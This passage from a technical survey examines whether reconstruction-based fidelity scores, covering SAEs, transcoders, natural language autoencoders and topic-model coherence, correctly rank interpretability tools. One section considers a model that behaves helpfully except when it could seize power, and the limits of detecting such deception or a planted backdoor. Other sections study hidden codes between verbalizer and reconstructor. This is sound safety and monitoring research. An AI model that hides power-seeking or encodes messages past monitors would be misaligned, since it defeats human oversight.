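SAEs trained on general text did worse on these tests than SAEs trained on such sentences. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that the general-text SAEs had also received less tuning, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. The bigger limitation is that someone has to know about the concept before collecting sentences that need it.

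### Whether 99.9% of the loss is enough

People sometimes care most about rare cases. For example, a model might behave as a helpful assistant except when it could seize power. The explanation "this model is a helpful assistant" would account for all of its loss on ordinary text, but the model would still be dangerous. To rule this out, an explanation would have to cover the inputs that trigger the bad behaviour, and nobody knows in advance which ones do. This objection doesn't apply if people deploy the explanation instead of the model.

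Defenders of the measure reply that nobody should use it as a safety test by itself. They want to use the explanation to look inside the model, which should reveal any part that checks for an opportunity to seize power. They might also use it to raise an alarm when the model does something the explanation doesn't cover. They argue that explaining a high percentage of the loss in terms people understand would be real progress, at least on tasks for which nobody could write a working algorithm by hand. They also argue that a deceptive model would probably think about its situation on a sizable share of ordinary inputs, so a checked explanation of 99.9% of the loss would likely include that thinking. They concede that the unexplained 0.1% could still be fatal, as could a planted backdoor.

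The replies make a good case for explanations that people understand and have checked against the model's internals. The increase in loss from splicing in a reconstruction doesn't show whether an explanation meets either condition. The 0.1% is also larger than it sounds. If the loss is 12.0 nats when zeros replace the activations, the 0.1% comes to 0.009 nats, enough to hide 18 concepts like the one above. A high percentage seems to be a useful sign of progress but not a guarantee, and both sides ended up saying roughly this.

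Gao and colleagues tried a test closer to what the defenders have in mind. They described each latent by the short token patterns that activate it, predicted its strength from those patterns alone, and rescaled the predictions to fit. They then spliced reconstructions built from these predictions into GPT-2 small, so a wrong description can raise the loss. The descriptions explained more of the model's performance than pairs of adjacent tokens would, and larger, sparser SAEs did better. Pairs of tokens are a very modest standard, so such descriptions fall far short of 99.9%.

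### A transcoder that memorises a data point

A tool can match a model's outputs and still compute them differently. This matters most for transcoders, which take a layer's input and predict its output through a few active latents. Researchers use transcoders as simpler replacements for the layer when tracing how a model reaches an answer.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic, demonstrates the problem on a layer that takes the absolute value of each input:

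yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Each input is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on such data learns the right solution, with one latent for the positive side of each input and one for the negative side.

Olah then made 5% of the training data a single repeated point p, with 1 in the first three places and 0 in the rest. The transcoder developed a latent that contributes

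p · ReLU( λ p·x − b )

to the output. With suitable values of λ and b, it is active on p and outputs p. The usual latents for the first three inputs shifted so that they no longer responded to p. The original layer has no special treatment of p, so this latent describes something that isn't there.

The pressure for sparsity causes the transcoder to memorise p, because memorising it takes one active latent while the correct method takes three. Olah found that memorising latents appeared only with both repetition and a sparsity penalty, and that the product of the two determined how much the transcoder memorised.

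When λ = 1, b = 2 and the other latents are ignored, the memorising latent correctly outputs 1 in each of the three places on p. If the first input drops to 0.9, the latent outputs 0.9 in all three places, while the real layer outputs 0.9, 1 and 1. Someone tracing the computation through the latent would conclude that each of the real layer's outputs depends on all three inputs, when it depends on only one. Splicing in the transcoder wouldn't reveal this error, because the output on p is correct.

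Olah's proposed remedy is to compare derivatives as well as outputs, by adding a penalty on

‖ J_layer − J_transcoder ‖²

where each J holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. Computing the full matrices would be very expensive, but multiplying both by random vectors gives a cheap estimate. In the toy problem, the penalty removed the memorising latent and left some of the others slightly off.

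Olah asks readers to treat all of this with low confidence. A transcoder might satisfy the penalty with latents that have large weights but are barely active. In a real model, where features share neurons, exactly matching derivatives may not be desirable. Each transcoder also has to reproduce the true output of its own layer, which limits how much its method can differ from the layer's. The note doesn't measure how often transcoders for language models memorise this way, though web text does contain repeated passages.

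Some methods for tracing circuits reproduce the original model's output exactly by construction. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes replacement models that, for a given prompt, add each transcoder's error back at every layer and position. The output would match however bad the transcoders were, so the match is no evidence that the latents are informative.

### Training on the output directly

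If the effect on the output is what matters, a tool could train on it instead of on squared error. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs to minimize the KL divergence between the model's normal and spliced outputs, together with a sparsity penalty. A second version also penalized squared error at all the later layers, though not at the SAE's own layer. These are three of their SAEs for layer 6 of GPT-2 small:

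| Training loss | Active latents per token | Latents in use | Splice cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| KL | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| KL and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

With the same number of active latents, both new versions had less than 45% of the splice cost of the standard SAE.

Part of the gain came from ignoring variance that the model doesn't use. In one case, the standard SAE had 593 latents clustered around a single high-variance direction, while the version with later layers had two latents there. For tokens after the first, replacing the activation's component along that direction with values from other inputs barely changed the model's output.

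The SAEs trained on KL alone produced reconstructions that led to later-layer activations far from the original ones, so the model was reaching similar outputs through different intermediate computations. Two training runs with different random seeds also produced quite different latents, and we can't tell from the output which set describes the original computation, if either does. Penalizing errors at later layers largely fixed both problems.

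Braun and colleagues consider whether their training runs into Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They answer that a good explanation should account for more of the network's performance, so it makes sense to train directly for how much performance is explained. But their results with KL alone suggest the worry was justified, since the SAEs scored well without following the model's own computation.

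It is less clear that the latents became more informative. Braun and colleagues had one language model describe each latent and another use the description to predict where the latent was active. At similar sparsity, SAEs trained on KL divergence and later-layer activations scored no better than standard ones. At a similar increase in cross-entropy from splicing, they scored better at layers 2 and 6 but not at layer 10.

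Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, got most of the same improvement with much less compute by training on squared error and switching to a mix of KL and squared error for the last 25 million tokens. This cut the added cross-entropy from splicing by 20% to 50%. On Gemma 2 2B, this schedule matched or beat training on the mix throughout, except for the sparsest SAEs.

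Much of what the extra training corrects seems to be simple. A small linear map applied to a finished SAE's output gave about 60% of the gain. Such a map leaves the latents unchanged, so they are no more informative than before. The error it corrects resembles the miscalibration that refitting removes from MSE. The raw increase in cross-entropy from splicing can therefore rank one SAE above another for reasons unrelated to what their latents represent.

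The short KL training had mixed results on the tasks in *SAEBench*. SAEs with a sparsity penalty got better at detecting known concepts with single latents and at editing one fact without disturbing related ones, but worse at removing a spurious correlation from a classifier. SAEs with a fixed number of active latents changed less, and partly in the opposite direction.

SAEs trained on KL and squared error throughout did notably worse on several of these tasks than standard SAEs given the short KL training, despite similar cross-entropy. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an audit that recommends against two of the tasks on which they did worse, which weakens this evidence. Karvonen suggests that the order of the training data may partly explain the gap, because KL training has to process whole passages and can't shuffle activations from different texts. Karvonen also suggests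 that these latents may be closer to what the model uses but harder to interpret with current benchmarks.

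## Text explanations scored by how well they rebuild the activation

Someone has to interpret an SAE latent or a lens's word list before there is a claim to check. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes sentences, and anyone can check many of them against the passage the model was processing. But NLA training doesn't include this check. The verbalizer and the reconstructor both learn only from the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one.

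### Warm start and reinforcement learning

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a plain copy of the model wrote nonsense when they gave it an activation in place of a word, so they began with a supervised stage called the warm start. They cut passages off at random points and recorded the activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 read each cut-off passage and listed the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learned to write this summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. Opus 4.5 never saw the activation, so its summaries are guesses about what the activation contains, and they mostly describe the passage.

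The warm start usually brings FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning then repeats these steps:

1. The verbalizer writes several texts for each activation in a batch.
2. The reconstructor turns each text into a vector. The closer the vector is to the original activation, the higher the text's reward.
3. The verbalizer's weights shift to make the better-rewarded texts more likely, minus a penalty for drifting away from the style of the warm start.
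4. The reconstructor takes one regression step on the same texts, with the original activations as targets.

FVE grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, raising FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors.

### Why a false text can score well

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale all activations to length 1. If the reconstruction also has length 1, the squared error depends only on the angle between the two vectors:

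‖h − ĥ‖² = 2 − 2 cos(h, ĥ)

This formula doesn't include the passage, so a text scores well if the activation can be rebuilt from it, whether or not its claims are true.

Suppose the passage is about a man called Mike, and the activation represents a man's English first name without specifying which one. If the verbalizer writes "James" in all such cases, the reconstructor learns from its regression steps that "James" stands for any such name. The error is then as low as for "a man with an English first name", and "James" is shorter. The tool that always reported the wrong sign scored well for the same reason, since its error fell to zero once a decoder reversed its output. An NLA's reconstructor does this decoding, but a person who reads "James" would believe something false.

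Šekrst and Geld describe the general problem as the difference between identifying a state and explaining it. In their example, an NLA text describes a state that responds to words like "sorry" and interprets it as the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to identify the state from the trigger words alone. If so, replacing the stated purpose with a false one would change the score only to the extent that the new wording changes the rebuilt vector.

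True claims start with an advantage. The reconstructor begins as a copy of the model and can already process English, so it should need little training to turn an accurate description into roughly the right activation. Most of the evidence on NLAs concerns how much of that advantage remains when the two halves train together.

### Five evaluations with known answers

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built five evaluations around facts they expected the activation to contain, and checked whether a grader could recover those facts from the NLA text. The tasks include classifying the passage, picking its true continuation and inferring traits of the user, such as occupation. They ran the evaluations at several points in the training of NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

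Performance improved as FVE rose in all three runs, although some gains were small. The Opus 4.6 NLA, for example, went from 83% to 86% on classification. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Natural language autoencoders*, reports that the texts become more informative as reconstruction improves, which fairly describes these results.

Among the three NLAs, the Opus 4.6 NLA had the lowest FVE throughout but did best on four of the five evaluations. Opus 4.6 is the most capable of the three models, so its activations may contain more of the information the evaluations test for. The three runs also differed in their settings and training budgets, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat them as separate demonstrations. NLAs have also helped auditing agents find a planted flaw, and edited texts can steer a model, but those results are better evidence of whether NLAs are useful than of whether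 FVE ranks them correctly.

A stricter test is whether a text distinguishes its own passage from a similar one. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, compare each text with a hard negative, which is the text for a closely related passage with a different answer. One passage might be about Alice lending Bob a book, and the other about Bob lending one to Alice. A language model that sees only the text answers a question such as who lent the book, and the score is

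separation = log( p(correct answer | matching text) / p(correct answer | hard negative) )

A text that mentions only the lending of a book scores 0. Within a few hundred training updates, the average separation rose from 0.6–1.1 nats to 1.2–2.4 nats for NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 12B and Apertus 8B. The texts therefore conveyed more than the general topic. Part of the increase could come from hard negatives becoming more misleading, which also raises the separation.

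The texts also depend on the activation, not only on the passage. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gave the same prompt to three models that had each learned to hint at a different secret word. The verbalizer produced three different answers, which it couldn't have done from the prompt alone.

### Improvement that stops early

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained 12 NLAs for Qwen3-8B, three with each of four designs. Scores on all their evaluations improved sharply in the first 100 of 500 reinforcement learning iterations. After that, the NLAs kept getting better at revealing secret words and concepts the researchers had injected into the model. But they got worse at showing when a book was written and which technique the model might be using on a maths problem, even though the reconstruction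 reward was still rising.

Bazzani and Mossing suggest that longer training drops information that matters less for rebuilding the activation in favor of information that matters more. If so, FVE can misrank even two checkpoints from the same run. Someone auditing a model's mathematical reasoning would be better off with the earlier checkpoint, even though its FVE is lower.

The NLAs also didn't improve after iteration 100 at revealing a blogger's age or whether a misleading hint had changed the model's answer. These two results may be flat because the activations hold little of this information, in which case more training wouldn't help.

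The same experiments provide some of the best evidence that NLA texts give a reader new information. For nearly all of 32 ways of asking, Qwen3-8B identified the blogger's age group, the book's period and an essay writer's native language more accurately from NLA texts than from the passages themselves. Li and colleagues' activation-reading methods had failed a similar comparison. The advantage depends on the reader, though, because Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B when both read only the passages.

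### Deleting claims one at a time

If the score depends on whether an explanation's claims are true, deleting a true claim should raise the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split texts from the Opus 4.6 NLA into claims and judge each against the passage. They then deleted the claims one at a time and measured the error. Deleting true claims raised the error more than deleting false ones. Among false claims, deleting those related to the passage raised it more than deleting unrelated ones. Both differences were noisy, and the researchers regard the reconstructor as only a weak check on any single claim.

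Šekrst and Geld read this result as evidence that the score measures closeness. A false claim about the right dynasty moves the vector to roughly the right place, and a true claim moves it closer. They also point out that the test covered only claims about the passage, so it can't show how claims about what the model is doing would score.

False claims stayed about as common throughout training, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had expected them to decrease, since true claims help reconstruction more. Whatever advantage true claims have in the score was therefore too weak to change what the verbalizer wrote.

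### Carthage

Researchers can test what reconstruction training corrects by putting errors into the warm-start summaries and seeing which ones remain after training. In one experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, they ended every summary with the same sentence, the Roman senator Cato's demand that Carthage be destroyed. The verbalizer learned to repeat it every time. Within 100 iterations of reinforcement learning, about 12% of the run, the sentence had disappeared from every text.

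They also had Claude express a love of Carthage throughout its summaries, mostly in metaphors, which should be harder to remove. By 100 iterations, only 9% of the texts still mentioned Carthage, and by 200, 0.6% did. At the end of the run, 2 of 1,000 texts mentioned it, and neither expressed any affection for it.

Reconstruction training removes sentences that are the same for every input. Such a sentence carries no information about the activation, and with a limit of 150 tokens per text, it takes up space the verbalizer could use for something else. This protects against one kind of bias from the warm start, but not against false claims that vary with the activation.

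### An NLA that starts from false descriptions

The same researchers then asked Claude to write a related but false summary of each passage. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, for example, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. At this stage, a reconstructor trained on the false summaries reached an FVE of only 0.33, compared with 0.61 for one trained on ordinary summaries.

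Reinforcement learning closed nearly all of the FVE gap. The NLA that started from false summaries finished at 0.68 and the control at 0.70. Claude Opus 4.8 then split the texts that both NLAs wrote for 1,000 new passages into claims and scored how true each claim was of its passage. It judged 0.7% of the claims plausible for the NLA that started from false summaries and 7.6% for the control.

Other warm starts reached similar scores with very different kinds of text:

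| What the warm start taught the verbalizer to write | FVE after reinforcement learning | Claims judged plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's ordinary summaries | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| False statements related to the passage | 0.68 | 0.7% |
| Only the last paragraph of Claude's summary | 0.67 | not measured |
| A quotation of the last 64 tokens | 0.67 | not measured |

The control scored 0.02 higher than the false-start NLA, but a second run of the control reached only 0.67, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

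More worryingly, the control's share of plausible claims fell from 21% after its warm start to 7.6% at the end, while its FVE rose. The score would therefore rank the finished false-start NLA well above the control just after its warm start, although the control's claims were about 30 times as likely to be plausible at that point.

A nearly always false text may score so well for two reasons. First, Claude didn't manage to make everything false. It almost always quoted the passage's last word correctly, and the paragraph about that word seems to matter most for reconstruction, so a few true words may account for much of the score, as the third row of the table suggests. Second, the false claims may vary with the passage in a regular way that the reconstructor learns to use, such as "James" for any man's name. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. It also used one small model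 and 20,000 documents, a fifth of the number in the original setup.

### Whether false claims become more common

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed flat on Claude models, while it rose sharply in the control above. Lek and colleagues' results are closer to the control's. When they retrained NLAs on their three open models, the share of claims the passage didn't support rose along with FVE. Across checkpoints, FVE had a correlation of 0.78 to 0.96 with an index that combines unsupported claims and writing defects. These correlations are slightly weaker evidence about truth than they look, because the index includes writing defects and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that writing quality declined during training.

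The studies differ as much in the share of claims supported as in the trends they found. Lek and colleagues found that 92.6% of claims from Anthropic's released NLA on Qwen2.5-7B were unsupported or contradicted, compared with 76% to 83% for NLAs on three larger open models. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, 64% of claims about themes were supported, compared with 28% of claims naming an entity and 24% of claims giving a specific detail. Larger models may have verbalizers that describe activations more accurately, but the groups also used different judges and passages, so these figures aren't strictly comparable.

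The Opus 4.6 NLA had an FVE of 0.61, so a ranking by FVE would put it below the false-start NLA on Qwen2.5-7B, whose claims were almost all false. That ranking is hard to defend, partly because FVE depends on how much each model's activations vary. People make the same kind of comparison when they quote a single FVE as a sign of how good an NLA is. Within one run, a higher FVE has usually meant that a grader could recover more from the texts, at least early in training, but it hasn't meant that a larger share of the claims was true.

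### Flipping a single claim

Deleting a claim also shortens the text, which may change the reconstruction for other reasons. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, replaced single claims with false alternatives and left the rest of the text alone. Reconstruction quality was

r = ( cos(ĥ, h) − c₀ ) / ( 1 − c₀ )

where c₀ is the average cosine between reconstructions and the wrong activations, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A claim counts as grounded if flipping it lowers r by more than a set threshold. A grounded claim may still be false, since grounding means only that the reconstruction depends on it.

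On the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA, r was 0.84, but only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded. The share ranged from 1.6% with the strictest threshold to 4.2% with the loosest. Dingeto treats the 2% as a lower bound because the method isn't sensitive. In a related check, the method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the flips missed grounded claims at a similar rate, still only about 7% of the claims would be grounded.

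The geometry explains why one claim matters so little. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured how far small edits moved the reconstruction on a released NLA for the same model. Changing one token moved it by 1.6 degrees, while the reconstruction was already 22 degrees away from the true activation. The movement was also almost perpendicular to the existing error. For a perpendicular shift of δ, an error of θ becomes θ′, where

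cos θ′ = cos θ · cos δ

With θ = 22° and δ = 1.6°, the error grows to only about 22.06°. This increase is close to the average of 0.06° that Denamganaï observed when an edit made one claim false.

Changing many details at once has a much larger effect. When another researcher replaced all the names, numbers and quotations in texts from one of Anthropic's released NLAs, FVE fell by 0.39. Rewriting the topics and styles while keeping the names lowered it by only 0.10. In the same test on an NLA for Qwen 3.6 27B, FVE fell by 0.22 and 0.07, even though about 90% of that NLA's specific details were false.

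### Names that convey a theme

These results seem to conflict with Dingeto's conclusion that the score depends on a passage's gist, not its specifics. One example is a text that names Bing Maps and the town of Redmond.

Both names suggest Microsoft and its mapping software, so replacing them with Stripe and Austin changes the theme as well as the details. A false name can also convey a true theme. In an example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the passage was about Korean historical records, and the NLA named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. The name was wrong, but it would have led both the reconstructor and a sensible reader to the right subject.

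Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading NLA texts for their themes. They also give more weight to claims that appear at several neighbouring tokens, because such claims were more often true. A reader who follows this advice ignores many of the false details, and probably benefits more from a higher FVE than someone who takes each sentence literally.

The two kinds of reading differed sharply in Denamganaï's main experiment. The reconstructor turned competing texts into vectors, and the text whose vector lay closest to the true activation won. The NLA's own text won all 320 comparisons against texts for other conversations, but 60.2% of comparisons against copies of itself with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright" (standard error 6.7 points, chance 50%).

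The second figure is hard to interpret because Denamganaï assumes that the NLA's original text is true. Lek and colleagues found that most claims from the released NLA on this model were unsupported, so some comparisons may have been between two false claims. No test of truth could rank such pairs, so they would pull the result towards 50%. The small angles are stronger evidence that the score hardly responds to single claims.

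### Codes that survive a paraphrase

A verbalizer and reconstructor trained together could also develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes lowered FVE only slightly. Denamganaï likewise found that a rewrite by an outside model typically moved the reconstruction only 2.1% of the distance to another conversation's text.

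These tests make it unlikely that the choice of wording carries a code. They can't rule out a code in the content, because a good paraphrase of "James" still contains "James". Dingeto found content codes in artificial data built from templates, where the true content of every activation was known. In all five standard training runs, the reconstruction came to depend on false statements. A reconstructor that had never trained with the verbalizer mostly ignored those statements but still responded to the true ones. Using an independent reconstructor is therefore a better test than paraphrasing. Nobody has shown that NLAs for large models contain such codes.

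### How much is averaging

Most of these failures come from claims that the loss never tests. Averaging adds a separate problem, which Lek and colleagues isolate. Let μ be the conditional mean of the activations that fit a text. If activations and reconstructions all have length 1, the lowest expected error for that text is

2 − 2 ‖μ‖

so the reward depends on the text only through μ. Suppose an activation points north, south, east or west with equal odds. A text that narrows it down to east or west carries one bit of information, but the mean is zero with or without the text, and the error stays at 2.

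An alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the text and a noisy copy of the activation, and the reconstructor has to remove the noise. A noisy copy might lie equally close to east and north, in which case the text rules out north. The text raises the reward, summed over many noise levels, by about ln 2 nats, which equals the one bit of information it carries.

| Model | Classification, standard NLA | Classification, Flow-NLA | Unsupported claims, standard NLA | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA |
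|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.7% | 80.3% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.2% | 83.8% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus 8B | 77.5% | 78.4% | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Flow-NLA made fewer unsupported claims on all three models and classified passages about as well, but on two of them it was somewhat worse at predicting how the model would respond. Its rate of unsupported claims stayed near or below its level after the warm start, while standard training raised the rate.

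This suggests that averaging contributes to the growth in false claims during training but doesn't cause most false claims, since over 60% of claims still lacked support under Flow-NLA. This breakdown is only rough. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the runs differed in other ways, which makes it hard to attribute the results to the new objective alone, and that this objective could still reward unsupported wording.

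### Rewarding true claims

To reward truth directly, Bazzani and Mossing added a language-model judge that rewarded true claims and penalized false ones for the last 50 iterations of training. Accuracy improved substantially, and the only clear drawback was that the NLA detected fewer injected concepts. When they used the judge throughout training, the texts became vague and full of hedges. A score for truth alone can therefore misrank tools too, because the statement that the model is processing text is true of every activation but uninformative.

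A simpler reward for the Qwen 3.6 27B NLA was the share of names and numbers in an explanation that also appeared in the passage. Over 800 steps, this share rose from 12% to 42% while FVE stayed at about 0.42, so false details were evidently not necessary for the score. But readers could already see the names copied from the passage, so the explanations may have gained less in informativeness than in accuracy.

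Dingeto tried rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims, which raised the reward but didn't improve results on the independent audit. The remedy that worked, RECAP, changes the model under study. During its training, small linear predictors learn to read chosen content from its activations, and the model learns to keep that content readable. On Pythia-160M, 44% of the context words in NLA texts were true with RECAP, compared with 6% without it. A separate linear probe could also check the claims, ranking true ones above false ones 96% of the time, up from 82%. RECAP covers only content that someone chose in advance, and adding it to a finished model requires further training.

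Denamganaï proposes testing NLAs against rival texts that differ in one claim, and adding a training term that rewards telling them apart. This would address the untested claims most directly, but it requires knowing which text is false. That is easy for claims about the passage but hard for claims about what the model intends, because the NLA was meant to help us find that out.

Šekrst and Geld focus on those harder claims. They want NLA reports to list what identifies a state separately from what the state supposedly does, and to mark claims about what it does as hypotheses until an intervention on the model supports them. They would also publish the rate of false claims about the passage as a minimum estimate of the rate among claims nobody can check. That seems a sensible default, but they concede that the two rates may differ. A verbalizer could be more reliable, or much less reliable,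 about a model's intentions than about the name of a Korean chronicle.

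## Human judgement and its automated substitutes

People have to learn from an interpretability tool's output, so an obvious check on a fidelity loss is to test the output on people. Researchers did this for topic models in 2009 and found one of the earliest clear cases of misranking.

### Finding the intruder

A topic model describes each document in a collection as a mixture of topics, and each topic is a probability distribution over words. One topic might give high probabilities to "film", "theater" and "director". The model's probability for a word w in a document d is

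p(w | d) = Σ p(w | z) p(z | d)

where the sum runs over the topics z. At the time, researchers often compared topic models by held-out likelihood, which is the cross-entropy of the words in documents kept out of training, with the sign reversed. The topics affect it only through the sum, so a model can predict words well with topics that mean little to a reader.

In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) devised two tests of the topics themselves. In one, word intrusion, a person sees six words in random order. Five are the most probable words in one topic, and the sixth, the intruder, is improbable in that topic but probable in another. Among dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow, most people pick out apple. If a topic's words have nothing in common, people have to guess. The score is the share of people who find the intruder.

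Topic intrusion tests whether the model gives documents the right topics. A person sees a document's title and opening sentences, along with four topics. Three of them have the most weight in the document according to the model, and the fourth has little. The person picks the one that doesn't belong, and the score is

log( weight of the true intruder / weight of the topic the person picked )

averaged over people. The best possible score is 0. If someone rejects a topic with a weight of 30% when the true intruder has 1%, the score is about −3.4.

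Chang and colleagues fitted three kinds of topic model to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, with 50, 100 and 150 topics each. Eight online workers did each task. The correlated topic model (CTM), which allows some topics to occur together more often than others, was generally the best predictor. It had the highest held-out likelihood in three of the six comparisons, and in five it ranked the words that actually occurred higher than the other models did. But it did worst on both human tests. Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), an older and simpler model, usually did best on word intrusion. Across the fitted models, a higher likelihood tended to go with a lower word-intrusion score.

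Chang and colleagues raise the possibility that the test itself may explain part of CTM's poor showing, because an intruder from one topic is hard to spot in a closely related topic, even when both make sense. The differences in likelihood were also small. On Wikipedia with 150 topics, CTM's lead over LDA was about 0.04 per word. The experiment is therefore better evidence that likelihood doesn't measure how clear topics are than that improving likelihood makes them less clear.

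### Coherence scores

Human tests are slow and expensive, so researchers looked for a formula that would give similar results. The most common one, normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI), measures how often two of a topic's top words appear near each other in a large body of text:

NPMI(a, b) = log( P(a, b) / ( P(a) P(b) ) ) / ( −log P(a, b) )

If two words each appear in 1% of short stretches of text and appear together in 0.5%, their NPMI is about 0.74, compared with 0 if they occur independently. Early studies found that the average NPMI of a topic's word pairs correlated with human judgement, and researchers largely stopped asking people to judge topics. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) examined 40 papers that introduced neural topic models. All claimed more coherent topics, but none had evaluated this systematically with people.

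Hoyle and colleagues then compared LDA with two neural models, using at least 15 crowdworkers per topic. They calculated that the eight used in the 2009 study were too few to detect differences reliably. D-VAE, one of the neural models, scored clearly highest on NPMI. People found the intruders in D-VAE's topics more often, but they rated the words in LDA's topics as more related. Across individual topics, the correlations between automated and human scores ranged from 0.17 to 0.48.

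To see how often automated scores would mislead someone choosing a model, researchers repeatedly drew two random sets of 50 topics and treated them as the outputs of two models. Depending on the formula and the data, 19% to 48% of the significant differences in automated scores had no matching difference in human scores.

One cause was that the formulas favoured obscure topics. People reported knowing the words in D-VAE's topics about 70% of the time, compared with over 90% for the other two models. But the human tests had a similar weakness. A topic containing "bedroom", "bath", "taxes", "listed" and "broker" comes from the newspaper's property listings, and only 23% of workers found its intruder. Someone who knew the newspaper would probably have recognized the topic.

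Automated scores and human judgements can still disagree when the judges have some expertise. In *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026) had ten philosophy students make nearly 4,000 judgements of topics from 16,917 articles on the philosophy of science. Of six kinds of topic model, Top2Vec had the highest automated coherence but the lowest word-intrusion accuracy, at 69%, while BERTopic had the second-lowest coherence and the highest accuracy, at 90%.

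In another human test from the same study, students saw eight words and decided whether they came from one topic or two. Top2Vec came first on this test. Prouteau and colleagues warn that the margins of error are wide, but the reversal makes sense because word intrusion tests whether a topic's words belong together, while the mixing test also depends on how distinct the topics are. A single ranking by "human judgement" would hide this difference.

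### Which image activates the unit

Researchers have adapted these tests to neural networks that classify images. A unit in such a network is a single detector inside a layer. Feature visualization shows what a unit responds to by starting with an image of random noise and adjusting it to activate the unit as strongly as possible.

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether these synthetic images help people predict a unit's behaviour. Participants saw reference images for a unit and then chose which of two new photographs also activated it strongly. In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% with photographs that activate the unit. With no references, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Photographs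 were also more helpful in a second experiment with 23 people, and experts did no better than laypeople.

This result shows that optimising an image for a unit's activation need not make it the most informative picture of what the unit detects. It is not an example of a fidelity loss misranking tools, because no such loss had ranked the two kinds of image. The accuracies are close to an upper limit, since the researchers chose photographs with extreme activations to make the task as easy as possible.

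### Matching a target with sliders

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (Ross, Chen and colleagues, 2021) provides a more direct comparison with MSE. It studies models that can generate an image or a curve from a few numbers. Each participant got a slider or a set of buttons for every number and had to make the model's output match a target. The target came from the same model, so even a model that rebuilt the original data poorly could produce the target exactly. Participants could skip a target after 30 or 45 seconds.

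In the table, the "true factors" model uses the numbers that generated the data, such as a shape's size and position. The variational autoencoder and β-TCVAE are autoencoders with extra training terms that tend to give each number a separate meaning. The semi-supervised model also learned from labels that identified the digit in each image. Every model used five continuous numbers, and the semi-supervised model also had a digit selector.

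| Data | Model | MSE | Targets matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple shapes | Autoencoder | 6.5 | 15% |
| Simple shapes | Variational autoencoder | 8.1 | 51% |
| Simple shapes | True factors | 8.9 | 75% |
| Curves | Autoencoder | 0.6 | 34% |
| Curves | Variational autoencoder | 3.3 | 63% |
| Curves | True factors | 0.0 | 83% |
| Handwritten digits | Autoencoder | 15.5 | 38% |
| Handwritten digits | Variational autoencoder | 16.2 | 40% |
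| Handwritten digits | β-TCVAE | 25.4 | 62% |
| Handwritten digits | Semi-supervised | 20.8 | 73% |

Each percentage is an average over 15 people. On the shapes, ranking the three models by MSE gives the reverse of their order by human results. On the digits, the plain autoencoder has the lowest MSE, but people matched the fewest targets with it. On the curves, the model with the true factors has the lowest MSE and the best human results, so a model with a low MSE can still be easy to understand.

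People could also do better with a high-MSE model because it draws a narrower range of images, which makes it easier to hit the target by accident. Ross and colleagues find that this can't explain everything, since people matched more targets with the semi-supervised model than with β-TCVAE, even though it had a lower MSE and so probably a wider range. Its digit selector helped a great deal, as all ten participants in a separate interview study mentioned. Ross and colleagues also excluded people who matched none of the seven digit targets. More of them had used a ten-number autoencoder than any other model, so the exclusions probably made the gap look smaller than it was.

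In a simpler human test, people saw an image or curve and examples of what changing one number did, then judged whether that number was low, medium or high. On the curves, with one way of showing the examples, people scored 81% with the autoencoder and 65% with the true factors. The difference wasn't significant after correction for the study's 435 statistical tests, but interviews suggest it arose because participants matched pictures by eye without working out what the numbers meant. Some true factors were also hard to judge this way, because a rotation near 0° looks the same as one near 360°.

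### Ratings of SAE latents

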